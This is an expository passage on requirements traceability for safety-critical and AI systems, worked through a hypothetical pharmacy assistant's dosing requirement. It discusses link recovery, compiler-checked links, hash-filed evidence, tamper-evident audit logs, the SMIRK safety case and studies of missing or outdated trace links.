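### Why recovered links are not a record of past reasoning

Even if the recovery software never made a mistake, it would find only artefacts that are related, but an auditor may need to know what the developers relied on when they approved a release.

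Suppose the pharmacy kept no links and approved an early version of its assistant, C0, in March. The reviewer accepted a test set, T11, as evidence for R7. T11 had 300 questions about children's doses, but the parent stated the child's weight in every one, so the test could not have exposed a breach of R7. In April the assistant gave a dose without asking the child's weight. A tester wrote T7 in June, and in September an auditor asks why the pharmacy had believed that C0 met R7. Software compares R7 with the current files and links it to clause 12 and T7. Both links are correct, but they mislead the auditor about the March approval, which relied on T11.

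Supporters of recovery can reply that developers usually keep old versions of their files, so the software could search the files as they stood in March. That would exclude T7. But the more accurate the software is, the more likely it is to reject T11 as well, because T11 does not test R7. The auditor would then conclude that the pharmacy had no test for R7, when a reviewer had actually trusted a bad one, and these two failures call for different remedies.

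Recovering links could have obscured the 737 MAX record in a similar way. Boeing had labelled the versions, so JATR could see that the safety assessment stopped at Revision C. Software that matched documents by subject might have linked the assessment to Revision E as well, since both concerned MCAS.

The word "recovery" adds to the confusion. Cleland-Huang and colleagues' handbook contrasts it with "trace capture", which means creating links at the same time as the artefacts. The handbook notes that "recovery" can imply that a link once existed and was lost, but the pharmacy never had a link between T7 and the March approval.

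A language model's explanations could make matters worse. If the model writes a reason for each link in September, it explains why the two texts seem related at that time. An auditor could easily mistake that explanation for the reviewer's reasoning in March, so the pharmacy should date it and mark it as generated by software.

Whether two artefacts count as linked can also depend on the purpose of the trace. Niu, Wang and Gupta (2016) had three groups of people trace the same requirement, one to verify it, one to change it and one to reuse it in another application. Participants judged around 20% of the links to be true for only one of these tasks. This favours recovering links on demand when a developer is making a change, since the search can fit the task. It also gives auditors another reason not to treat a link inferred for one purpose as proof of what somebody used for another.

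Reconstructing the reasons for past decisions can be expensive. Ingram and Riddle mention, as an extreme case, a project that had to rehire former engineers to find out why they had made their original design decisions.

Supporters disagree about how far recovery can replace a matrix in regulated work. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, argues that people often mistake a duty to maintain "bidirectional traceability" for a duty to create a matrix. Cleland-Huang is more cautious, saying that safety-critical projects typically need links in both directions for certification and that developers are likely to store them in a traditional matrix despite the cost.

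The pharmacy could keep a smaller permanent record and still answer the auditor. At each approval, it would record which results the reviewer accepted for each high-ranked requirement, which configuration produced them, and why the reviewer accepted them. If ten of its 40 requirements ranked high, it would write ten entries per release, or about 250 a year. These entries would need little of the upkeep that is the main argument against keeping links. They describe past decisions, so a later change to the prompt does not make them wrong. The pharmacy could then recover many of its other links only when somebody needs them.

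Such a record has to be made at the time. *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes THEMIS, an AI system for repairing code. THEMIS records its interpretation of the requirement before it edits anything, then the repair and its rationale, and then the evidence gathered after the repair. An auditor can therefore compare the repair with an interpretation recorded before it.

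## The case for recording links automatically as the system is built

People can make mistakes when they fill in an approval record. If the pharmacy's reviewer is in a hurry on release day and types C1 instead of C2, the record is wrong. Some engineers would therefore automate as much of the recording as possible. They think links go stale because developers store them separately from the things they describe. In Schlathölter's example, a developer deletes the function that implements a requirement and gets no warning from the tracing system.

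They propose making links part of the build, the automated steps that turn a project's source files into a running system. The pharmacy's build might be a script that assembles the system prompt from its clauses, connects it to the model, runs the 25 test sets and releases the new configuration to customers. The script could record the links as it runs, or stop with an error when a link no longer fits.

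### Notices when a requirement changes

Event-based traceability, which Cleland-Huang and others proposed in the early 2000s, works like a subscription. Torkar and colleagues describe its three components. A requirements manager publishes a message whenever somebody changes a requirement. An event server stores which artefacts have subscribed to which requirements, and forwards the message to those artefacts. A subscriber manager collects the forwarded messages.

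The pharmacy would subscribe clause 12 and T7 to R7. If somebody extended R7 to frail adults, the people responsible for the clause and the test set would hear about it the same day. But the prompt changes far more often than R7, so the pharmacy would also need notices about changes to the prompt. It would have to subscribe T7 to clause 12 as well, and T7's owner would get far more notices.

Many of those notices would be false alarms. *A Rule-Based Change Impact Analysis Approach in Software Architecture for Requirements Changes* (2016) points out that event-based traceability treats everything directly or indirectly related to a changed item as possibly affected, and cannot identify false positives. The paper proposes an alternative that considers the kind of change and how the requirements relate to each other.

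Its example is a system that monitors patients remotely. One requirement covers both storing a patient's temperature and warning the doctor when the temperature crosses a threshold. Someone proposes adding information about the patient's condition to the warning. The rules carry this change to the narrower requirements about warning the doctor and showing the alarm on a screen, but not to the one about storing temperatures, so the engineer looks only at the parts of the design that show the alarm. For this to work, someone has to classify every change and every relation between requirements. Even then, the engineer may find that none of the suggested parts needs changing.

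Torkar and colleagues found nine articles on event-based traceability, none of which included an experiment, survey or case study. The main worked example, a web conferencing system with 300 requirements and 250 initial links, showed only that the method was feasible. *UOOR* (2025) presents a proof-of-concept tool that lists changed requirements beside the code they affect. Neither demonstration shows whether people would still read the notices after the first few hundred.

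### Links that the compiler checks

A program that no longer builds is harder to ignore than a notice. Schlathölter's ReqToCode uses this fact to protect links between requirements and code:

1. At regular intervals, software reads the current requirements from the tool where the project keeps them.
2. It generates a named constant for each requirement, containing the requirement's title, status and version. Developers review these constants and add them to the code.
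3. Developers mention the constant wherever they implement or test the requirement.
4. The compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, stops with an error if it meets a name that no longer exists.

An ordinary comment such as "implements R7" gives no such protection, because it stays in the file after somebody withdraws R7. ReqToCode also allows a grace period, during which a withdrawn requirement produces warnings. The build fails only when the software removes the constant.

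The pharmacy could apply part of this idea to its system prompt, even though prompts aren't compiled. It could keep each clause in a small program that names the requirement behind it, and have the build assemble the prompt from those programs. The colleague who deleted clause 12 to shorten the prompt would then have seen R7 named beside it. If the pharmacy withdrew R31, the build would stop until somebody removed the clauses about tone or assigned them to another requirement.

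ReqToCode is much weaker when a requirement is reworded than when it is removed, and rewording is probably more common. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to check a sensor's range becomes a requirement to check its range and unit. The constant keeps its name, so the code still compiles. ReqToCode can only compare dates. The requirement changed on 18 February 2026 and the code last changed on 29 January, so the code may be out of date.

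The software also warns when the code is newer than its requirement. If the two checks work exactly as described, they would flag nearly every link, since one date is almost always later than the other. A spelling correction in the code on 19 February would also replace the first warning with the second, even though nobody had looked at the units. IBM's approach depends on the date when a person last confirmed the link, which would be a better basis for comparison.

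Schlathölter accepts that the compiler can't detect when a developer implements a requirement without mentioning its constant. The same is true when an AI tool writes the code. Schlathölter says that AI-written code fails to build if it "does not reference a valid Traceable" (the name for these constants), but this can only be true of code with an invalid reference, because code with no reference compiles normally.

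The evidence for ReqToCode consists of a small worked example and Schlathölter's own tool, Ariadne, which handles Java, C and C++ and traces its own requirements. Schlathölter gives no figures for how many links stayed correct or how much work the tool saved.

### Evidence filed under its contents

Another approach links each result to the exact files that produced it. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one.

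Before each release, the pharmacy's build could list the fingerprints of the system prompt, tools, filters and settings, along with the model's version name, and compute a fingerprint of that list to identify the configuration. It would then store T7's result under both the configuration's fingerprint and T7's own.

Suppose an editor changes one word of clause 12, from "Before giving any dose for a child" to "Before giving a dose for a child". The fingerprints in this table are invented and only four characters long.

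| Item | Before the edit (C1) | After the edit (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 7f3a | c81e |
| Tools, filters and settings | 44d0 | 44d0 |
| Model version | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| Whole configuration | e52b | 09d6 |
| T7 | b617 | b617 |
| Stored result of T7 | 300 passes | None |

The build finds no T7 result under 09d6. The 300 passes are still on file, but they are recorded under e52b, so the build can't use them as evidence about C2. It has to run T7 again or stop the release.

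This removes a weakness of Jaradat and Graydon's method, which depends on people remembering to update version numbers. According to *Resolute* (2014), the Evidential Tool Bus, a system for managing safety evidence, instead used timestamps to find out-of-date analyses and reran only those. Fingerprints have an advantage over timestamps because a file saved without changes gets a new timestamp but keeps the same fingerprint. If the pharmacy's editor restored the word "any", the prompt's fingerprint would return to 7f3a and the old result would apply again.

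A fingerprint, like a version number, shows that something changed, but not how much the change matters or whether it invalidates a result. If the editor had replaced "Before" with "After", the assistant might give the dose before asking for the weight, which would breach R7. The table would look much the same as it does for the harmless edit, and the build would rerun everything in both cases.

The model row also has the same weakness as Jaradat and Graydon's manifests. If the supplier silently updated the model, the configuration's fingerprint would stay the same unless the pharmacy had the model's files and could fingerprint them.

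### Recomputing part of a safety argument

Hashes can also help keep a whole safety argument up to date. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied a newer version of the bus to the safety argument for a system that parks a car without a driver. The system's main safety requirement is that the moving car must not hit a pedestrian.

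They write the argument in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule gives a conclusion and the conditions that establish it. The top rule concludes that the parking system is safe if three conditions hold:

- The requirements are valid, and engineers have translated them into a formal specification.
- The components that detect objects, plan the route and control the car are each safe.
- The whole system has the necessary testing and monitoring.

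Further rules break these conditions into smaller ones until a tool can supply evidence for each. One tool searches simulations for situations where the parking system fails. The bus runs the rules, stores the tools' output under hashes, and returns either a full set of supported claims or the step that failed.

If somebody changes the requirements, the bus uses the rules to find the claims this could affect. It always re-establishes claims that use the requirements directly, but it re-establishes those later in the chain only if the new run has changed something they rely on. For example, if engineers reword a requirement and the formal specification comes out the same, they may not need to retest the object detector.

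This would help the pharmacy less, because any edit to the prompt would still mean rerunning all 25 test sets. It would reduce only later work, such as the estimate of monthly breaches, which the pharmacy would need to redo only if T7's result had changed. But a language model may word its replies differently in each run, so if T7's result file contained the full replies, its fingerprint could change even when the number of passes did not. The pharmacy would have to store the number of passes separately and base the estimate on that.

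Sorokin and colleagues call their work "preliminary experience". It covers parts of the argument for one parking system, and they still plan to connect all the tools that a complete safety case would need. They do not measure how much work the partial reruns saved. People also have to write and check the rules by hand, which Sorokin and colleagues found manageable for simple arguments. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) reports that the original version of the software last changed in 2016, and that other researchers later revived the project and connected it to Jenkins, a widely used program for automating builds.

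### Logs that reveal tampering

Stored results can show what the pharmacy tested, but not who approved C2 or when customers began using it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological log for both kinds of information.

Software adds an entry when a developer starts or finishes fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples), when an evaluation ends, and when a configuration goes live or its settings change. Monitoring software adds entries while customers use the system, for example when a safety filter blocks something. People use a short form to record approvals and exceptions, with the reasons and any conditions. Ojewale and colleagues want developers to treat prompts as versioned assets, so an edit to clause 12 would get its own entry.

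To make tampering visible, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. For example, entry 40 might record the approval of C1 and entry 41 its release. If somebody later changes the date in entry 40, the entry's contents no longer match its fingerprint. If they also replace that fingerprint, entry 41's fingerprint no longer matches, because the software computed it from the old one. A program can check the log from the beginning and report the first mismatch.

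Ojewale and colleagues say that this check also shows whether anyone has truncated the log, but the chain can't guarantee that by itself. Deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain with no mismatches. Anyone who controls the whole file can also change an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. The pharmacy could guard against both by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside body every week. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping and digital signatures for stronger versions, but their demonstration program uses only the chain.

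The log can also be used to control releases. An organisation could require an approval entry before any release entry, so the pharmacy's build would stop until somebody approved C2. Suppliers could also contribute to the log by publishing signed references to their own records without revealing the contents. The pharmacy could then see a model update that its own fingerprints would not reveal, provided the supplier recorded it.

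The log can link a fine-tuned model to the version of the dataset that trained it, but not to individual examples. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, do not link back to the training data by default. If the pharmacy fine-tuned a model on 5,000 conversations and the model began to skip the weight question, the log would identify the 5,000 conversations but not which of them were responsible.

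Ojewale and colleagues also warn that a log shows the order of events but not that one caused another. They built a small open-source library and illustrated its use with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes. They have not tried it in a working organisation, and they leave the question of whether such logs change anybody's behaviour to future research.

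### Provenance and adequacy

Automatic records are good at establishing provenance, which means where a piece of evidence came from and which versions went into it. A record can do this perfectly even when the evidence is inadequate to support the claim.

The March approval of C0 relied on T11, although none of T11's questions could expose a breach of R7. Automatic recording would not catch this. T11's code would name R7 and compile. The build would file 300 passes under C0's fingerprint, and a rule that R7 holds if T11 passes would mark R7 as established. The log would contain a genuine approval in an unbroken chain, and every check would succeed. The auditor would at least learn that the reviewer had relied on T11.

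The designers of these tools generally accept this limit. Schlathölter writes that ReqToCode guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". Sorokin and colleagues did not establish how confident anyone could be that their testing tool had found every failure. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that choose and run tests for language models and record the exact dataset and settings. A person still has to approve the choice of tests, because a poor match can invalidate the results.

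Automatic checks can also go wrong if the list of required evidence comes from the evidence itself. *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) studies whether withdrawing test records can change the obligations those records are supposed to meet. If the pharmacy's build made its list of required tests from the test files it found, deleting T7 would also remove it from the list, and the release would go ahead. The list should come from the requirements, and the build should not be able to shorten it.

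The pharmacy could reduce needless alerts by using different triggers for human judgements and test results. The build can rerun T7 after every edit, but a pharmacist's judgement that T7 is the right test for R7 depends mainly on the wording of R7 and T7. If the pharmacy recorded that judgement against the fingerprints of both, the pharmacist would usually have to review it only when one of them changed, and not when someone edited a comma in the prompt. The pharmacist would also have to review it when the assistant's capabilities changed. For example, if the assistant began to accept photographs of medicine labels, a test set containing only typed questions would no longer be enough, even though neither fingerprint had changed.

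The build could also partly check adequacy by removing clause 12 from a copy of the prompt and running T7 on that copy. If the assistant still passed all 300 questions, either the model asks for the weight even without the clause, or T7 cannot detect when it doesn't ask. A pharmacist could find out which by reading a few of the replies.

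## The case for judging learned models by tests instead of links to components

If the assistant still asked for the child's weight after the pharmacy removed clause 12, that behaviour would have to come from the model itself. Nobody could identify the part of the model responsible, because training had spread what it learned across billions of parameters. One response is to judge the model only by its measured behaviour instead of looking for such a part.

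A link from R7 to the model would be true but nearly useless. If the pharmacy added a column to its matrix for the model, it would have to mark all 40 cells, since every requirement depends on the whole model. A reviewer would learn nothing about R7 in particular from that column, and a new model version would put all 40 links in doubt.

### Why requirements stop at the model

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) is an early statement of the problem. It starts from DO-178C, the aviation standard, under which engineers refine each requirement by splitting a function into smaller ones until a programmer can write the code without further information. A dose calculator, for instance, reads a child's weight, looks up the dose per kilogram, multiplies the two and checks the result against a maximum. Each step can have its own requirement and its own few lines of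 code.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally can't break the functions they give to neural networks into low-level requirements. If engineers could split "recognise a pedestrian" into steps that a programmer could write, they would not need a network. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of hand-designed software by finding better ways to divide up the problem. If this argument is right, better record-keeping would not supply the missing link, because there are no low-level requirements to link.

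The argument applies only partly to R7. A programmer could easily write the rule "no weight, no dose". The difficult step is recognising that "How much syrup can my little one have?" is a request for a child's dose, because nobody knows how to write rules that cover every parent's wording.

The European Union's aviation safety agency has noticed the same gap. In a report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the agency describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic".

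Aravantinos and Diehl also considered having software automatically link each parameter to the training examples that had influenced it most. They rejected the idea, arguing that nobody could yet interpret the role of a single neuron, one of a network's small computing units, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the link. That claim is now out of date. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) produced descriptions of neurons in one open model that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage rather than to random text. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neither result yet lets the pharmacy usefully link R7 to the parts of the model that meet it.

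### Links to data and decisions

Aravantinos and Diehl still use links, but they replace detailed requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the parameters: the training dataset, the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and the learning configuration, which covers all other settings down to software versions. Developers can link a trained network to the exact version of each. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) similarly treats datasets, preprocessing steps and training settings as the origin of a model's behaviour, and specifies which records of these developers should save.

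Such records show how developers made a network, but not why its training data suits a requirement. For that, Aravantinos and Diehl propose a domain coverage model, which breaks down the situations that a requirement covers. If a network must recognise obstacles in cities, the breakdown might include one-way streets and roundabouts, and developers would link every training image to the part it illustrates. A part with too many images is probably too broad, and one with too few is probably too narrow, though Aravantinos and Diehl don't specify how many is too many.

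The pharmacy has no access to its supplier's training data, but it could break down the questions in T7 in the same way. Five age groups and six common medicines make 30 combinations, with ten questions each if the testers spread them evenly. The breakdown would reveal any combination with no questions. But a finer breakdown leaves fewer questions per combination, so the results for each one are weaker evidence. Ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for that combination, even though the 300 passes together support an overall limit of 1%.

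Choices of architecture and settings need a different kind of justification, because engineers mostly arrive at them by trial and error. Aravantinos and Diehl propose that developers link each version of a network to the previous one and to that version's score, so a reviewer can check that every change was an improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. Requiring everyone to start from a simple approved network and change it in small steps would make cheating harder, but might be too restrictive in practice.

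SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The criticism is fair because a network can learn the wrong lesson from well-chosen examples. The proposal also doesn't cover networks that developers first trained for another task. This excludes most of the pharmacy assistant's training, which the supplier finished before anyone wrote R7.

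### Where the links end in SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When the radar shows a collision less than four seconds away, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A smaller network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. Ordinary code then applies common-sense checks, such as rejecting a pedestrian detected in midair, before SMIRK brakes.

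SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split it into one requirement about missed pedestrians and another about "ghost braking", when SMIRK brakes for something else. Ten more requirements set targets for performance and robustness. A matrix links these 12 requirements to 19 requirements for the data. One of the data requirements is that the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

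From there the links continue to about 185 GB of simulated images and to the tests, but none of them leads inside the network. The safety case treats the trained pedestrian detector as a single file of about 14 MB, with a log of how the team trained it. Borg and colleagues use test results to show that the file meets its requirements. They argue that testing suits a network this complex better than mathematical proof, whose methods are less mature. The guidance they followed warns that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

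Requirements can still be linked to the parts around a network. The ghost-braking requirement is linked to the anomaly detector and the common-sense checks, and a reviewer can read the code for the checks. Zietsman makes a similar point about system prompts. A prompt is a fixed text, so a reviewer can confirm that every rule in it has some means of verification, however much the model's replies vary.

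### Why test results need links

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that relying on tests still requires links, because a test result is also an artefact. It must be linked to its requirement and its configuration, and there must be a reason to think the test is adequate. Lee and colleagues define the argument in a safety case as the justification that joins a claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case that omits this argument and rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence.

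SMIRK's results show why these links matter. An independent team tested the pedestrian detector with and without the anomaly detector, using images not used in training. The limits in this table come from the written requirements.

| Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
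| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% (fails) | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% (fails) |

The anomaly detector removed most of the false positives, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972. A report that gave the best figure for each requirement without naming the configuration would combine results that no single system achieved.

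Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, because their test report allows two or more misses in 3% of sequences. However, the requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so only 1% may have two or more. Perhaps somebody changed one figure without updating the other. Under the written requirements, neither configuration passes all four tests.

Other links in the safety case have similar faults. The data specification lists 20 requirements, but the matrix has columns for only 19. Borg and colleagues also link the test on partly hidden pedestrians to the fourth requirement in a list about complete data. That requirement concerns camera angles, and the one about hidden pedestrians is sixth. They had added the third and fourth items to a list from earlier work, so the requirement about hidden pedestrians was probably fourth originally, and they seem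 not to have updated the link.

An outsider can find these mistakes only because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, the thresholds and the results for both configurations. Their separate results for different groups of pedestrians are just as useful. With the anomaly detector on, the system missed the only man in these test images, a construction worker, in 3.8% of images, compared with 0.13% for the only woman. The overall accuracy of 94.4% would not have shown this difference, which matters because SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

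In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. Those two drives count as passes because the tests check only whether SMIRK starts to brake. The test results can't show whether that is good enough, because the answer depends on what the requirement was meant to achieve.

The SMIRK safety case therefore includes separate arguments that the test images were sufficient, that the test platform resembled the one on which SMIRK would run, and that the testers were independent of the developers. The pharmacy would need similar arguments for T7. If an editor had rewritten clause 12 six times until the assistant passed, the 300 passes would partly reflect how well the clause suited those 300 questions. The pharmacy should record that the editor used T7 to revise the clause, and should test the final version on questions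 the editor has not seen.

Feakins and colleagues think even well-linked tests are not enough. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, not because test flights ended without a crash. They want AI developers to justify their decisions in the same way, from before training until they retire the system.

The comparison is weaker for learned models. An engineer can use mechanics to explain why a thicker fan blade should survive a collision with a bird. A developer who adds training examples about children's doses can say why the model should improve, but often has to test it to find out whether it did. Much of the evidence for development decisions would then also be test results.

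The pharmacy could come closer to the aircraft maker's position by moving part of R7 out of the model. If children's doses could come only from a calculator that requires a weight, a reviewer could link that part of R7 to a few lines of code and check them by reading. The pharmacy would still need T7 to check that the assistant recognises questions about children and never answers them without the calculator.

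## How often trace links are missing or out of date

Whether the pharmacy should keep all its trace links, a few or almost none depends partly on how often links are missing or out of date. A full matrix would be easy to defend if one link in a thousand went out of date each year. If a third did, a matrix left uncorrected for a year would mislead anyone who relied on it.

Researchers have shown that safety projects often lack trace links that their standards require. They know far less about how quickly recorded links become out of date, and most existing figures are for other kinds of links, such as web addresses in code.

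### Missing links in safety projects

The best-known evidence comes from medical devices. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to assess the products' safety promptly. According to Rempel, all ten manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, missing chains of links, redundant links and links at an unhelpful level of detail.

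Ten submissions are enough to show that such problems are common, but not how common. If "almost all" means nine out of ten, and the ten were a random sample, the true share of deficient submissions could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The finding is a count of submissions, not links, so a manufacturer that omitted one important chain could count the same as one that omitted half its links. These manufacturers also knew that a regulator would read their documents, so projects without that incentive may well do worse.

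For a thesis, Rempel wrote software that compares a project's records with the links a safety standard requires, and used it to count links in four projects. TOPCASED-SAM and TOPCASED-REQ are parts of a toolset for engineers who model systems, GeneAuto turns such models into program code, and RAMI controls network traffic in the Linux operating system. The table shows the results for DO-178B, the predecessor of the aviation standard DO-178C.

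| Project | Links recorded | Missing because the project kept no links of that kind | Missing from kinds that the project did keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPCASED-SAM | 250 | 3,480 | 8 |
| TOPCASED-REQ | 56 | 2,115 | 0 |
| GeneAuto | 209 | 1,383 | 167 |
| RAMI | 553 | 1,377 | 74 |

The counts of missing links include chains as well as single links, so one gap can be counted several times, and dividing one column by another would not give the share of links that are missing. In each project, at least 89% of the gaps arose because nobody had made any links of a required kind. In the pharmacy example, this would mean never linking any test set to its results, rather than linking 24 of them and forgetting T7. Rempel suggests that such gaps point to a failure in the development process, whereas a single missing link is more likely to be an oversight. Gaps where a whole kind of link is missing are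 also easier to find, because a script can detect them using only a list of the kinds that ought to exist.

The standard determines which links count as missing. TOPCASED-SAM lacked 3,488 links and chains under DO-178B but only 1,313 under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Some of RAMI's gaps may not be real, because Rempel could not access its test cases.

Rempel also studied 17 companies, about half of them in finance, insurance or retail, through interviews of three to six hours each. Interviewees explained what their projects used trace links for, and Rempel worked out which kinds of link those uses required. Every project lacked at least one kind, and the median project lacked three. A finance project, described by a compliance manager, lacked eight, the most of any. Rempel compared each project with what it needed for its own purposes, so an overly strict regulator can't explain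 these gaps. But Rempel did not see the companies' files, so the results depend on how well interviewees knew their own records.

*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2015), a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar summary, reports similar problems in seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Mader co-wrote both the summary and the FDA study and supervised Rempel's thesis. The seven projects also probably include some of Rempel's four.

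In *When Traceability Goes Awry*, a different group of researchers worked with a telecommunications company that had thousands of developers. They needed links from requirements to tests to find out why the company's testing effort did not match the quality of its software, but the company had no such links.

The researchers tried to link requirements to tests indirectly. The company linked requirements to issue reports, which describe faults. If each issue report had named the code change that fixed the fault, the researchers could have followed the change to the tests, but only about 10% of the reports did. They then searched the developers' descriptions of code changes for mentions of issue reports and found few. They read 50 descriptions at random and found that automatic tools had filled in most of them for other purposes. They had to stop before they could test a solution.

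Plans to recover links when needed may therefore fail, because the method depends on records that developers may not have kept. But the company was also delivering large systems on time to satisfied customers, and the researchers came to doubt that such links were as necessary as academics claim. That doubt is reasonable for billing software, where customers notice many of the faults, but less so for the pharmacy's assistant, because a parent who receives a plausible but wrong dose may not notice the error.

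### Staleness in other kinds of link

Missing links can be counted in a single version of a project, but measuring how quickly links go out of date requires checking the same links repeatedly. Perhaps for that reason, writers on traceability usually say that links decay without saying how fast. *R2Code* describes links as frequently missing, outdated or inconsistent, Rempel writes of gradual decay, and Schlathölter describes progressive degradation, but none gives a rate.

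*9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments* (Hata, Treude and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of ageing links in software. It covers web addresses in comments, the notes programmers write in code for each other. Programmers often add these links to credit a source or point to a licence. The study collected links from 25,925 projects. Of the 382,650 distinct addresses, 9.1% led to a "not found" error. In a sample of links to rarely used sites, 37% were dead. Developers had revised fewer than 9% of the sampled links since adding them.

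Hata and colleagues also checked whether link targets that still existed had changed. They sampled 372 links to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and found that 76% of the linked discussions had changed since a programmer first linked to them, for instance because someone had edited a question or answer or added a new answer.

Neither percentage can be used to estimate the share of requirement links that are stale, because these links point to web pages. A web page usually belongs to somebody else, whereas the pharmacy controls R7, clause 12 and T7. Some of the dead addresses were typing errors or invented examples that had never worked, and a Stack Overflow discussion with one new comment may still support the code that cites it. The 9.1% was also measured at one time across links of many different ages, so it doesn't show how many stop working in a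 month or between releases.

Hata and colleagues sent corrections for some of the dead links, and all nine projects that responded accepted them. This shows how easily developers overlook dead links, even when they are willing to fix them.

References from a project's documentation to its own code are a closer comparison, because the same developers control both the documentation and the code. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, checked the documentation of more than 3,000 projects for references to functions, settings or other named pieces of code that no longer exist. Their software looks for names that were in the code when somebody last edited the document but have since disappeared from it entirely.

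For example, developers of Google's glog project renamed a setting in June 2018, but a page of installation instructions kept the old name. After Tan and colleagues reported this and another outdated name on the page, the developers deleted the page.

Of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference at the time of the study, and 82.3% had had one at some point. The references had typically been out of date for years before anyone fixed them. These percentages are a poor guide to how likely a single link is to be outdated, since a project with hundreds of references is counted even if only one is outdated. They also exclude cases where a programmer changed what a function does but kept its name, because the software doesn't detect them. This kind of staleness matters a great deal to the pharmacy, where a check that clause 12 exists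 would not reveal that an editor had weakened it.

### The nearest figures for AI

Similar evidence is beginning to appear for files that AI systems read. Many developers now give coding agents (AI programs that write and change software) written instructions in a file stored with the code. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Treude and Baltes checked such files in 356 projects and found outdated references to code in 23.0% of them.

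*Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which a combat specification still named data fields that the developers had replaced. A coding agent followed the specification and wrote code that calculated damage in an obsolete way. The code looked correct, and the error was found only in testing. Outdated documents misled agents in that project at least twice. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines three more real cases in depth, but its search was meant to find examples rather than count them.

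Like the pharmacy's system prompt, an instruction file for a coding agent is written by people in ordinary English for a language model to follow. But the references in these studies link instructions to code, not requirements to the clauses and tests that meet them. The 23.0% is also a share of projects, not of links, so it can't be used as a decay rate for R7.

No published study appears to give a general rate at which requirement links go out of date in ordinary software, or any rate at all for AI systems.

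### Keeping links up to date automatically

The research that comes closest to measuring how requirement links go out of date was meant to repair them. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) includes a summary of the Trace Link Evolver by its designers, Rahimi and Cleland-Huang. The program starts with one version of a project's requirements and code, and the links between them. When a new version arrives, it compares the two versions and looks for predefined types of change, each of which has rules for adding or deleting links. For instance, if a programmer splits a block of code in two, a rule might link the new block to the requirement that the old one met.

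The designers tested it in three ways:

- Eleven programmers modified two applications written in the language Java.
- The designers ran several variants on Dronology, a live project at their own university, some of which asked a person to review the changes.
- They applied the program across 27 releases of Cassandra, a large database system.

Its links were significantly more accurate than those from software that compared only the wording of the requirements and the code. The designers also found that updating existing links gave better results than generating them from scratch.

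That comparison is useful for choosing between upkeep and recovery, but it doesn't show how fast links decay. Measuring decay would have required comparing the updated links with the original ones left unchanged. If 95% of the original links had still been right after 27 releases, the program would have had little to repair. The summary doesn't include precision, recall or the number of links that changed between releases.

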